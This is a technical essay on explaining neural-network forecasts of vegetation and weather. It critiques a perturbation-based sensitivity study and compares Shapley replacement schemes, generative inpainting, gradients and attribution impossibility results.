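Verma and Saha conclude that rainfall affects NDVI most, with a ratio of about 12:2:1 for rainfall, temperature and pressure, and that pressure has little or no direct effect.

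The ratio of the sensitivities depends on the units. If pressure were in kilopascals, its sensitivity would be 0.015, more than four times that of temperature. A millimetre of rain, a degree and a hectopascal are not equally large changes in the weather, so the ratio of two sensitivities is a poor measure of their relative importance. If we treat the sensitivities as slopes and multiply each by the range of its variable's shifts, all three results are in units of NDVI. Rainfall still has the largest effect, but the effect of pressure nearly equals that of temperature. This comparison also depends on how far the analyst chose to shift each variable.

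The fitted curve for pressure, however, varies by only about 0.02 between 990 and 1,040 hPa. Both results could be right if pressure raises the predicted NDVI in some groups or weeks and lowers it in others, since these effects cancel in an averaged curve but not in a sum of absolute differences.

The temperature results are harder to reconcile. For scenes with high NDVI, the printed curve is $0.0001x^2 + 0.0044x + 0.5805$, which rises by about 0.009 per °C between 10 and 40 °C, nearly three times the reported sensitivity.

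### Why rainfall ranks first

For rainfall, the printed parabola is

$$y = -0.0034x^2 + 0.0252x + 0.5554.$$

It peaks at $0.0252 / (2 \times 0.0034) \approx 3.7$ mm, although the text gives the peak as around 4 to 5 mm. Rounding of the coefficients can't explain the difference.

The parabola also shows where the high sensitivity comes from. Applied to the average rainfall of 1.5 mm, the seven shifts give means from −0.5 to 11.5 mm. Applying the sensitivity formula to the parabola at those seven values gives 0.0175, close to the published 0.0183. About 85% of this total comes from pairs of shifts in which the wetter series has the lower predicted NDVI. If the slopes keep their signs, their average is −0.012 per mm.

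Rainfall ranks first mainly because predicted NDVI falls under extreme rain. It rises by less than 0.02 from 1.5 mm to the peak, then falls by about 0.21 by 11.5 mm. The slope between the unaltered rainfall and the first positive shift, of 2 mm, is only 0.008 per mm, less than half the published sensitivity.

A decline is plausible because too much water can harm plants, but it could equally come from the network's behaviour on inputs unlike its training data. Studies of real vegetation don't settle the question. Verma and Saha cite one in which NDVI fell as rainfall increased in Tianjin and another in which it rose with rainfall in the upper Yellow River basin.

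Another explanation of a vegetation forecaster produced a different ranking. In *Explainable Earth Surface Forecasting under Extreme Events*, Pellicer-Valero, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2024) trained a larger ConvLSTM on about 40,000 locations worldwide. They considered LIME and occlusion impractical for such large inputs, so they used a gradient-based method. For 24 South American scenes in October 2019, the strongest weather predictors were temperature and surface pressure. During the heatwave and drought of October 2020, they were evaporation and the heat it carries away from the surface.

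This does not refute the CSP ranking, because the network, the places and the inputs all differ. The leading inputs in ordinary conditions were long-term averages for the time of year, which the network may have used partly to identify the season. Surface pressure also falls with altitude, whereas EarthNet2021 uses sea-level pressure, which corrects for altitude.

### Shifts beyond natural weather

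Many of Verma and Saha's shifts push the weather outside natural bounds, although they say the shifts stay within them. They put the dataset's average temperature at about 20 °C, so the largest shift produces a mean of 40 °C over 150 days and nights. A pressure of 990 hPa is common in a passing storm but not as an average over five months.

The rainfall shifts are the most extreme. Each time step holds average daily rainfall, so adding 10 mm at every step adds 1,500 mm over the 150 days, when the average total is about 225 mm. It also removes every dry day. The plotted curves run from −2 to 12 mm, so they include negative rainfall. Diaconu and colleagues had avoided both extremes in their rainfall test by keeping every value at or above zero and raising the average by at most 3 mm a day.

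Some evidence suggests that the network copes poorly with unusual heat. EarthNet2021 includes a separate test on the hot summer of 2018 in northern Germany. Diaconu and colleagues report a score of 0.214 there, 0.020 above a forecast that repeats the average of the input images. On ordinary test samples, the margin was 0.064. The 2018 test also uses longer inputs and forecasts, so heat may not be the only cause. But that summer tests the network much less severely than a five-month mean of 40 °C would.

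The shifted weather also conflicts with the satellite images. CSP shifts the weather at all 30 time steps, including the first ten, for which the network also receives real images. After a shift of +20 °C, the network receives 50 days of extreme heat alongside images of fields that grew in normal weather. The forecast depends on how the network handles this mismatch.

### The assumption of independent inputs

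CSP explicitly assumes that the input variables are independent, but high pressure usually brings dry weather, and rainy summer days tend to be cool. Because the variables are related, shifting temperature alone creates combinations of them that are rarer than the shifted temperature itself.

Wi and Steinschneider (2024) tested a very similar change on river models, for which the right answer is partly known from physics. In *On the need for physical constraints in deep learning rainfall–runoff projections*, they raised temperatures in 212 watersheds around the Great Lakes by 4 °C and left rainfall unchanged. Their models also received potential evapotranspiration, the amount of water that would evaporate and pass through plants if the supply were unlimited. It can be calculated mainly from temperature or from the energy available at the surface, but the temperature-based method exaggerates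 its increase under warming.

Three conventional models built on physical processes predicted a median decline in river flow of 17–25% with the temperature-based calculation and 6–9% with the energy-based one. An LSTM predicted a 20% decline even with the energy-based calculation. It had been more accurate than the conventional models on historical flows, but it had learned to use temperature as a stand-in for evaporation, because the two rise and fall together in the historical record. A second LSTM, trained on 531 watersheds across the United States, predicted a 25% decline. It was more stable when many inputs changed together.

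The same thing could happen in the vegetation forecaster. If warm weeks in the training data were usually sunny, and the network has no input for sunshine, it may attribute an effect of sunlight to temperature.

*HydroTuring* (2026), a benchmark that checks water models against physical laws, found that an LSTM flood model failed every test that moved its inputs outside its training conditions. In one test, adding 120 mm of rain lowered the predicted runoff by 0.18 mm a day. Raising the temperature changed the model's predictions in the right direction but often too little, and the change was larger when the fixed description of the local climate was altered too. Leaving one input unchanged can therefore weaken the response to altered weather, as the unaltered satellite images may in CSP.

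### What the grouping changes

Each sample gets the same 19 versions whichever group it belongs to. The groups therefore have no influence on which inputs the network receives. If we average the groups' NDVI curves by size, we get exactly the curve for the whole dataset:

$$\sum_{S} \frac{|S|}{N}\, \bar{y}_S(\delta) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{NDVI}(x_i + \delta).$$

The right-hand side is partial dependence on a uniform shift, so CSP is partial dependence with a sensible rule for varying a whole field, reported separately for each type of weather.

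That rule improves on overwriting single values because it keeps a storm intact and a warm week warmer than the week before.

Reporting by group also helps reduce the cancellation of opposite effects in partial dependence, since samples with spring and summer weather, for example, can have separate curves. The published sensitivity ignores signs, however, so a group that gains 0.0034 per degree gets the same score as one that loses 0.0034 per degree. Verma and Saha found almost the same sensitivities in all groups and merged them into one number per variable, but the groups may still respond in opposite directions. If the standard deviations in the table describe the spread between groups, the sensitivities themselves also differ considerably, because the standard deviations are 41% of the average for temperature and 47% for pressure.

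The fitted curves are more informative. The temperature and rainfall curves bend more strongly in scenes with low NDVI than in greener scenes. The groups can't explain this difference, because they contain no information about the land. Verma and Saha propose adding crop type, elevation and building density. They also planned to study delayed effects of weather and to replace the constant shifts with smoothly varying noise. Their paper appears to have remained a preprint since 2024.

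### Limiting changes to what each group contains

Groups can reduce extrapolation if they limit which values a sample may receive. *Model-agnostic Feature Importance and Effects with Dependent Features* (Molnar, König and colleagues, 2020) presents such a method for tabular data. The method trains a decision tree to predict the variable being studied from all the others. The tree splits the data into groups in which that variable depends less on the other inputs. The method then calculates partial dependence within each group and draws the curve only between the group's lowest and highest values of the variable.

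In one of their examples, the outcome depends only on $x_1$, but $x_2$ has a correlation of about 0.72 with $x_1$. A conditional average therefore makes $x_2$ look influential. The group curves for $x_2$ are correctly flat and lie at different heights because the groups differ in $x_1$.

For rainfall, this approach would change CSP in two ways. First, the groups should depend on temperature, pressure and perhaps the land, but not on rainfall. CSP groups samples by all five variables, so the samples in a group have similar rainfall patterns and offer few alternatives to swap in. Second, the perturbed rainfall should stay within the group's range. If mean rainfall in a group ran from 0.8 to 2.6 mm, the curve would cover only that range. On the printed parabola, NDVI changes by about 0.025 over that range, compared with 0.22 over the full range of shifts.

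An analyst could give each sample the rainfall series of another sample in its group instead of adding a constant. Every series would then be real, with natural dry spells and no negative values. Diaconu and colleagues similarly proposed taking scenarios from earlier decades or from a comparable region. Replacing only the last 20 time steps would also keep the early weather consistent with the satellite images.

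*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) describes explanations computed within such groups as true to both the model and the data. This is true only to the extent that the groups remove the dependence between variables. In a simulation with 3,000 samples and ten inputs, Molnar and colleagues compared estimates of a variable's conditional importance with the correct value. When the variable depended on two others through sudden steps, their group-based method had a mean squared error of about 1, compared with 145 for the next best method. When it depended linearly on all nine others, the error was about 900 to 1,000, compared with 141 for a method that predicted the variable with a random forest. Weather is more like the second case, because each value varies smoothly with many others.

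More groups would reduce the remaining dependence but leave fewer samples in each. *Conditional Feature Importance with Generative Modeling Using Adversarial Random Forests* (2025) identifies this need for enough data as an obstacle for subgroup methods. Molnar and colleagues require at least 30 samples per group by default, but CSP groups only average 30. They also prove that if the variable is independent of the others, a group with $n_k$ of the $n$ samples gives the same expected curve as the full dataset but with $n/n_k$ times the variance, which is 51 times for the group of 465.

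An analyst who mainly wants to find opposite effects could group samples by how the model responds instead of by weather. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) presents GADGET, which splits samples into groups so that a variable's effect is as uniform as possible within each one. The software package *Effector* (2024) computes effect curves for such groups in tabular data. This approach could show whether the vegetation forecaster's response to rain depends more on season, temperature or initial greenness. It would not make the altered weather realistic, so the limits on rainfall would still be necessary.

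Swapping rainfall between samples in the same group can still put a downpour on a hot, high-pressure day. Two samples may share the same general temperature pattern, but their rainy days rarely coincide. To avoid this, the new rainfall would have to fit the rest of the weather at each time step, and a few hundred groups are too few to ensure that.

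## Conditional replacement, generated inputs and gradients

Choosing rainfall that fits the rest of the weather at every time step would be a form of conditional replacement. This keeps the altered inputs close to real data, but it can assign importance to an input the model ignores because that input carries information about one the model uses. Marginal replacement avoids this error and reflects how the model uses its inputs, but it evaluates the model on combinations of inputs that may never occur. Any method that replaces part of an input has to choose between these two approaches or find a compromise. Gradient methods don't replace any inputs, but they have other limits.

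### Credit for an input the model ignores

Consider the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, which never uses $x_2$. The two inputs are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.95, and each has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. We want to explain the prediction when both inputs equal 2.

An input's Shapley value is the change in the average prediction when we reveal that input's value, averaged over the two orders in which we could reveal the inputs. The average prediction depends on how we fill in the hidden values.

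| Inputs we know | Marginal replacement | Conditional replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only $x_1$ | 2 | 2 |
| Only $x_2$ | 0 | 1.9 |
| Both | 2 | 2 |

The columns differ only when we know $x_2$ but not $x_1$. Marginal replacement then draws $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$, so the average stays at 0. Conditional replacement draws values of $x_1$ that occur alongside $x_2 = 2$, and these average 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. Revealing $x_2$ therefore changes the average by 1.9 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, which gives it an attribution of 0.95. For any correlation $\rho$, the conditional attributions are

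$$\phi_1 = x_1 - \frac{\rho x_2}{2}, \qquad \phi_2 = \frac{\rho x_2}{2},$$

while the marginal ones are $\phi_1 = x_1$ and $\phi_2 = 0$. Under conditional replacement, an input that the model never uses gets almost half the credit. LIME with equal weights and all four masks gives the same numbers.

The misplaced credit arises because some masks hide $x_1$ and keep $x_2$. Occlusion hides one input at a time, so with conditional replacement it correctly gives $x_2$ a score of zero. But hiding $x_1$ lowers the average prediction only from 2 to 1.9, so the only input that matters gets a score of 0.1. A rainfall cell would likewise look unimportant because its neighbours reveal its value.

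### The case for each kind of replacement

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use a binary version of this example to argue for marginal replacement. They treat the model's inputs as causes of its output. Rainfall and pressure depend on each other in the real world, but anyone can change one number in the network's input without changing the others. This intervention breaks the link between the changed input and the rest, so the rest should keep their usual distribution, whatever value we set. The argument doesn't require knowing how the weather works. SHAP, a widely used package for Shapley values, was designed with conditional replacement as the goal and marginal replacement as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation the right choice and warn against trying to bring it closer to conditional replacement.

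The opposing argument is that a model's output means little where it had no training data. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues tested this in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020), using a problem with a known answer. They generated 10,000 samples of 20 inputs each. In 99% of the samples, every input was a noisy copy of one hidden value, either 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five inputs copied the opposite value. A model learned to detect these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give the five highest scores to the first five inputs.

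With marginal replacement, a quarter of the explanations were wrong at the lowest noise level and two-thirds at the highest. Conditional replacement made far fewer errors. Marginal replacement combines parts of 0-samples with parts of 1-samples, which creates new outliers that the model detects. This is strong evidence that marginal replacement can mislead, but the test favoured conditional replacement because Frye and colleagues knew the formula behind the data and could draw conditional replacements exactly, which nobody can do for weather.

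In another experiment, Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then adjusted it to depend less on the person's sex. The two networks made the same prediction in 98.5% of cases. After the adjustment, the importance of sex fell to zero under marginal replacement but hardly changed under conditional replacement. They conclude that marginal replacement can hide bias. The marginal score is still accurate, because the adjusted network ignores the recorded sex and infers similar information from other inputs. The conditional score is more useful for checking whether the network treats men and women differently, and the marginal score for predicting what would happen if a clerk entered the wrong sex.

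Chen and colleagues similarly distinguish explanations that are true to the model from those that are true to the data. In their credit example, they used records of issued loans and set each borrower's highest-ranked inputs to their means, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell faster when the ranking came from marginal replacement. This was almost bound to happen because, for their linear model, the marginal attribution is $\beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$, where $\beta_i$ is the input's coefficient and $\mu_i$ its mean. The model's output falls by exactly this amount when the input is set to its mean.

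Their biological example used real measurements of 1,000 genes and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The fitted model had picked some genes from correlated groups and ignored others that mattered. Conditional replacement found more of the 40 because it spread credit across correlated genes. Spreading credit would not help if the correlated inputs had no effect. In the vegetation case, conditional replacement could credit sea-level pressure with an effect of rain even if neither the network nor the plants responded to pressure.

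*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which uses knowledge of the causal relationships among the inputs to separate each input's direct effect from its effect through other inputs. For a weather forecast, the analyst would have to specify how rain, pressure and temperature influence one another over time, which is much of what a weather model computes.

### Filling the gaps with a generative model

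*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the need to estimate conditional averages as a disadvantage of conditional replacement. An input with 20 regions has about a million possible masks, and each needs its own conditional distribution. The practical solution is to train one generative network to fill in the hidden regions for any mask.

Diffusion and flow models do this by turning random noise into a realistic sample in many small steps. A flow model learns a velocity $u$ that says how each value should change at each stage:

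$$dX_t = u(X_t, t, c)\, dt .$$

Here $X_t$ is the partly formed sample and $c$ is the information that guides it. For inpainting, or filling in part of a weather map, $c$ would include the regions the mask keeps. Different noise gives different fillings, so the analyst should generate several for each mask and average the resulting forecasts. With 1,000 masks and ten fillings per mask, one explanation takes 10,000 forecasts.

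If the generator is accurate, this average approaches $m$, the average prediction over realistic fillings, and the replacement effect disappears. To avoid generating samples, Frye and colleagues also propose training a second network to predict the model's output from the unmasked part of the input. The prediction that minimizes expected squared error is $m$. This method is more stable, but the second network works for only one model, while a generator can be used with several.

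Another approach is to change the input's latent vector and decode it into a new input. Moving a storm this way could change the wind, pressure and rain together, which a mask can't do. But the analyst then learns the effect of the whole latent change, not of any single variable.

### Recent methods for time series

TimeX++, which Zheng and colleagues developed from a 2024 method of the same name, learns the mask and the filling together. One network assigns every value in the series a probability of being kept. A second network takes the kept values, with noise in place of the rest, and generates a complete series $\tilde{x}$. Leaving out some smaller terms, training minimises

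$$\text{mismatch}\big(f(x), f(\tilde{x})\big) + \alpha \cdot \text{mask cost} + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\tilde{x}} \,\|\, P_x\big).$$

The mismatch term preserves the classifier's prediction. The mask term pulls the mask probabilities towards a target. The default target is 0.5 when the method explains a prediction and 0.1 when it looks for a change that would reverse it. The last term penalises differences between the distributions of generated and real series. This penalty can only reduce the off-distribution problem, although Zheng and colleagues write that it eliminates the problem. It also compares whole distributions, so individual generated series may still be unrealistic.

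The generator may also learn to preserve the classifier's output. If the mask's position reveals the class, the generator could add evidence for that class. The explanation would then show which inputs the generator needs, and these may differ from the ones the classifier used.

In *TimeSAE*, Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026) perturb time series in latent space. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that encodes each series as a few active components from a large dictionary and then reconstructs the series from them. To test a component, they change its value, decode the result and run the model being explained on the new series. They report more faithful explanations than earlier methods on eight datasets.

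They also prove that their method ranks the effects of such changes correctly if errors in the decoded series have a small enough effect on the model's output. This condition is hardest to check where training data are sparse, because there are no real series to compare with. The dictionary can also be too large, because they define it to have at least as many components as the input has numbers. It would contain more than 6 trillion weights for the weather in an EarthNet2021 sample, but only tens of thousands for the 150 scene averages.

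*NVExplain* (Li, Ravikiran and Gautam, 2026) compares an explanation method that uses realistic perturbations with one that uses none. Both are applied to MOMENT, a general-purpose forecasting model, which predicted the next 72 values of a series from the previous 512. The first method rearranges blocks of the series and changes the strength of its cycles, which preserves much of its structure. It then fits a sparse linear model, as LIME does. The second, called semantic flow, measures how much the model's latent vector changes as the input window moves forward in time.

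Each explanation was tested by replacing the past values it ranked highest with the dataset's mean. A forecast step passed if this changed the forecast enough, and clearly more than replacing random or low-ranked values did. The table shows the percentage of steps that passed. TimeSHAP is a version of SHAP for sequences, and integrated gradients adds up a model's slopes between a reference input and the real one.

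| Method | Transformer temperature (ETTh1) | Exchange rates | Influenza-like illness | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 13.9 | 17.3 | 17.0 | 7.4 |
| TimeSHAP | 99.1 | 67.6 | 44.4 | 64.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 83.8 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 48.5 |
| Semantic flow | 99.1 | 88.9 | 67.1 | 96.3 |
| With realistic perturbations | 96.8 | 59.9 | 50.6 | 72.1 |

Realistic perturbations did worse than semantic flow on all four datasets. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam attribute this to the linear model, which is a poor fit for strongly nonlinear forecasts. The test may also have contributed, because it inserts the flat mean values that the realistic perturbations were designed to avoid.

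The high scores for semantic flow are less impressive than they look. With $m_\tau$ for the size of the latent change at time $\tau$, the published score for the past value at lag $j$ and forecast step $h$ is

$$S(j,h) = \sum_{a=0}^{j-1} m_{t-1-a}\, e^{-a/s_h}.$$

Each further lag adds a nonnegative term. If the experiments followed this formula, the ranking of the lags was the same for every input and every forecast step, whatever the model had learned. The paper describes attributions concentrated on recent values, so the test may show only that these forecasts depend heavily on the recent past.

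### Why generators inherit the coverage problem

A generator learns which replacement values are realistic from data, usually the same data that trained the forecaster. If that data contains almost no hot, wet summers, the generator will mostly produce dry weather when it fills in the rain for a hot summer, so the explanation rarely tests heavy rain in the heat. If the analyst forces the generator to produce heavy rain, both the generator and the forecaster have to extrapolate.

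Dobra, Pidstrigach and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Climate Science with Generative Flow Models*, ran into this limit with cBottle, a diffusion model that generates 45 atmospheric variables from the sea surface temperature, the date and the time of day. They caution that the model is not guaranteed to generate physically plausible weather for sea temperatures outside its training range, for example 2 °C warmer. When they computed sensitivities for long-term average sea temperatures instead of real ones, the sensitivity maps showed artificial tile patterns.

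Training the generator on more data would help make its inputs realistic. cBottle was trained on both the historical weather record and a climate simulation, and a similar generator could produce hot, wet summers that EarthNet2021 lacks. But the vegetation forecaster would still not have been trained on such summers, so its output may be unreliable even for natural-looking weather, as Verma and Saha argue.

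One could also avoid generated inputs entirely by fitting the linear model to real samples near the one being explained. *A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) proves a bound on how much worse such explanations can fit new data than the data used to build them. The bound is tighter for wide neighbourhoods, but a simple model usually fits those less well. With weather series, the nearest real samples are often far away, so a neighbourhood with enough samples would hardly be local.

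### Gradients at real inputs

A gradient measures how fast the prediction changes as each input value moves away from its real value. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients in training, can calculate $\partial f/\partial x_i$ for all 2,457,600 weather values in one backward pass. Meteorologists have long done the same with adjoint models, which carry sensitivities backwards through a physics-based forecast to its starting conditions. *Using data assimilation tools to dissect GraphDOP* (2025) points out that the two calculations are equivalent.

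The gradient needs no artificial input, so it avoids the sharp edges and impossible combinations that masks create. But it still describes changes to one value at a time, and real data may never vary that way. Equally accurate networks can divide an effect differently between inputs that vary together, as with the correlated sea temperatures, so good forecasts don't guarantee that the individual slopes match the physics.

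### The Lorenz-63 study

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, compared a network's slopes with exact ones. They used the Lorenz-63 system, a classic example of chaos with three variables:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y-x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28-z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z .$$

Its state circles within one of two lobes, shaped like a butterfly's wings, and crosses between them at irregular intervals. Differentiating the equations gives the exact effect of a tiny change in the starting state. A small network trained to forecast the state 0.25 time units ahead explained 99.99% of the variance.

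The model's explanations tended to agree least with the equations where its forecasts were best. Between the lobes, where a small change can send the state to either side, its forecasts were less accurate than within the lobes, but its explanations agreed better with the equations. Higgs and colleagues measured how unevenly the system stretches disturbances in different directions. As this unevenness increased, forecast error rose slightly (rank correlation 0.23), while explanation error fell for six of the seven methods (−0.46 to −0.80).

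They argue that errors grow slowly within the lobes, so a network can have the wrong slopes there and still forecast well. This is plausible, but their measure of agreement may also contribute. They compared the directions of the two sets of slopes. When one direction dominates, as it does between the lobes, a network that gets that direction right scores well even if the smaller slopes are wrong.

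The study also shows that methods can disagree because they measure different things. For example, multiplying each slope by the input's value gives zero credit to any variable that equals zero, however steep the slope. Across the system, these products had almost no correlation with the slopes when signs were included.

### Four networks and an exact adjoint

Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for whole maps in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*. They simulated a fluid heated from below and cooled from above, in which warm plumes rise and circulate. They trained four networks on the same 50 simulations to forecast temperature and velocity on a 128 × 64 grid. The networks' average forecast errors stayed below about 12% for 100 steps.

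For 20 new simulations, the researchers calculated how the average temperature in a small target area after 20 steps depended on the earlier state. The simulation's adjoint supplied the correct sensitivities.

| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Relative error of sensitivities | Cosine similarity with the adjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | nearly 2 | 0.3 |
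| AFNO | 3 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | nearly 2 | 0.3 |

Three of the four networks had a relative error above 1, which is worse than a map with zero sensitivity everywhere would score. The correct sensitivities formed a continuous band upstream of the target, along the edge of a plume that would later reach it. The Swin Transformer broke this band into patches of opposite sign and exaggerated the sensitivity near the target, although its forecasts were almost as good as the best network's.

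Although the networks misrepresented the fluid, their gradients were faithful to the networks themselves. When the researchers made small but finite changes to the starting state, each network responded much as its own gradient predicted. Several AI weather models use a version of the Swin design, but they are much larger and are trained on different data, so this result doesn't show that they have the same fault.

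Real forecasts rarely have an exact adjoint for comparison. Chen, Zhan and colleagues instead ran three checks on the sensitivities of a network that predicts El Niño. The sensitivities were stable across 11 events, predicted the network's response to larger changes, and matched known precursors. The researchers describe these results as consistent with established dynamics, not as direct validation.

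### GraphCast and a conventional weather model

Higgs and colleagues describe a 2026 study in which Tian and colleagues compared GraphCast's sensitivities with those of MPAS-A, a conventional weather model. GraphCast's gradients were numerically exact, but they included a spurious sensitivity at the location of the disturbance and lacked the upstream pattern expected from physics. They also overstated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten. NeuralGCM, which combines a physics-based core with learned components, had noisy sensitivities across vertical levels.

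An earlier comparison, for the cyclone Xynthia, was more favourable. Baño-Medina and colleagues (2025) found that the storm's intensification was sensitive to the same narrow band of moisture in the AI model SFNO and in a conventional model. SFNO's sensitivities were smoother but had a similar pattern. The two results may differ because of the networks, the weather or the quantities examined. Chen, Zhan and colleagues note that an AI model and a conventional one may also differ in resolution and in the processes they represent, so a mismatch alone doesn't prove that the network's gradients are wrong. Their fluid experiment avoids this problem because the networks were trained on the same simulation that supplied the adjoint.

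### What a gradient cannot tell about large changes

A gradient describes a model's response to very small changes, and the model may respond quite differently to large ones. For example, the invented rainfall model from earlier counts rain only up to 5 mm a day. In a series with 20 dry steps and 10 steps with 6 mm a day, the gradient is positive at the dry steps but zero at every wet step, because slightly more or less rain there does not change the output. A gradient map would make the rain that fell look irrelevant, but removing it would cut the counted average from 1.67 mm to zero.

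Integrated gradients deals with this by adding up the slopes on a straight path from a reference input $x'$ to the real one:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

If the reference is a series without rain, the path passes through 1, 2 and 3 mm, and the wet steps get full credit. But the method again runs the model on artificial inputs. For example, the midpoint between two real weather maps, each with a storm in a different place, contains both storms at half strength.

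For forecasts, the size of a disturbance matters even more because it grows over time. Pu, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone*, note that linear sensitivities are valid only for small disturbances and short forecasts. They used the gradients of FuXi in a repeated search for the disturbance that changes a five-day forecast most:

$$\max_{\delta x}\ \big\| M(x + \delta x) - M(x) \big\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta x\| \le \delta,$$

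where $M$ is the forecast model, $\delta x$ the disturbance and $\delta$ the limit on its size. For 12 cyclones in the western Pacific, the disturbances they found grew faster than random ones, both in FuXi and in a conventional model. The second result matters because such a search could easily have found a weakness peculiar to the network. The method identifies where a forecast is most vulnerable, but it doesn't show how much the existing weather in a region contributed.

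### The impossibility theorem

One might hope that an attribution method with good mathematical properties would at least show how the prediction responds to a moderate change. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that two popular properties are no guarantee of this. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction over a chosen baseline:

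$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)],$$

where $\mu$ is the distribution of baseline inputs. It is linear, in their sense, if a model that is a sum of separate terms for each input gets attributions that depend only on each input's own term.

Suppose two models take rain as their only input, both predict an NDVI of 0.60 at 3 mm, and both average 0.50 over the baseline. Completeness gives rain an attribution of 0.10 in each, even if the first model's prediction rises with rain between 2 and 4 mm and the second's falls. Predictions outside that range can always be chosen to keep both averages at 0.50. Linearity extends the argument to many inputs, because when a model is a sum of single-input terms, rain's attribution depends only on the rain term.

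The theorem has two main conditions. The baseline must include values outside the range the question is about, as a training dataset or an all-zero input normally does. The model class must also be flexible enough to behave in any given way inside that range and vary freely outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models don't.

Under these conditions, suppose an analyst uses only the attribution to decide whether more rain raises the prediction. In the worst case over all possible models,

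$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Sensitivity is the chance of recognising a rising prediction, and specificity is the chance of recognising a falling one. No rule that uses only the attribution can guarantee better results than a coin toss, which gives 0.5 for both. The same limit applies to deciding whether the prediction responds to rain at all.

The worst case may not be typical of trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of several table and image datasets. They tested whether the attributions showed how predictions responded when one input changed by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients did little better than guessing. Plain gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables, but every method was close to guessing on images.

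The theorem covers SHAP with marginal replacement and integrated gradients. It doesn't cover LIME, whose coefficients need not add up to the required total, or plain gradients, which reliably detect the response to a sufficiently small change. It also doesn't cover conditional Shapley values when inputs are correlated, because they break the linearity condition by crediting $x_2$ in the model $f = x_1$, which doesn't use it. That is not a reason to prefer them for this purpose. KernelSHAP's success on the additive sea-temperature benchmark is compatible with the theorem, because that test concerned how much each cell had contributed relative to a baseline, not what a further change would do.

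*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a separate limit for correlated inputs. If two equally accurate networks rely on the same two inputs in opposite order of importance, an explanation method must rank the inputs differently for each network, rank them wrongly for one network, or leave them unranked. Averaging over retrained networks can make a ranking more stable, but the ranking no longer describes any single network.

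Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. To learn whether slightly more rain raises the predicted NDVI of a scene, an analyst would run that scene with several slightly different amounts of rain, producing a short ICE curve. This takes far fewer forecasts than LIME and answers the question about the network directly. For larger changes, the analyst again needs rainfall that fits the rest of the weather and resembles something in the training data.
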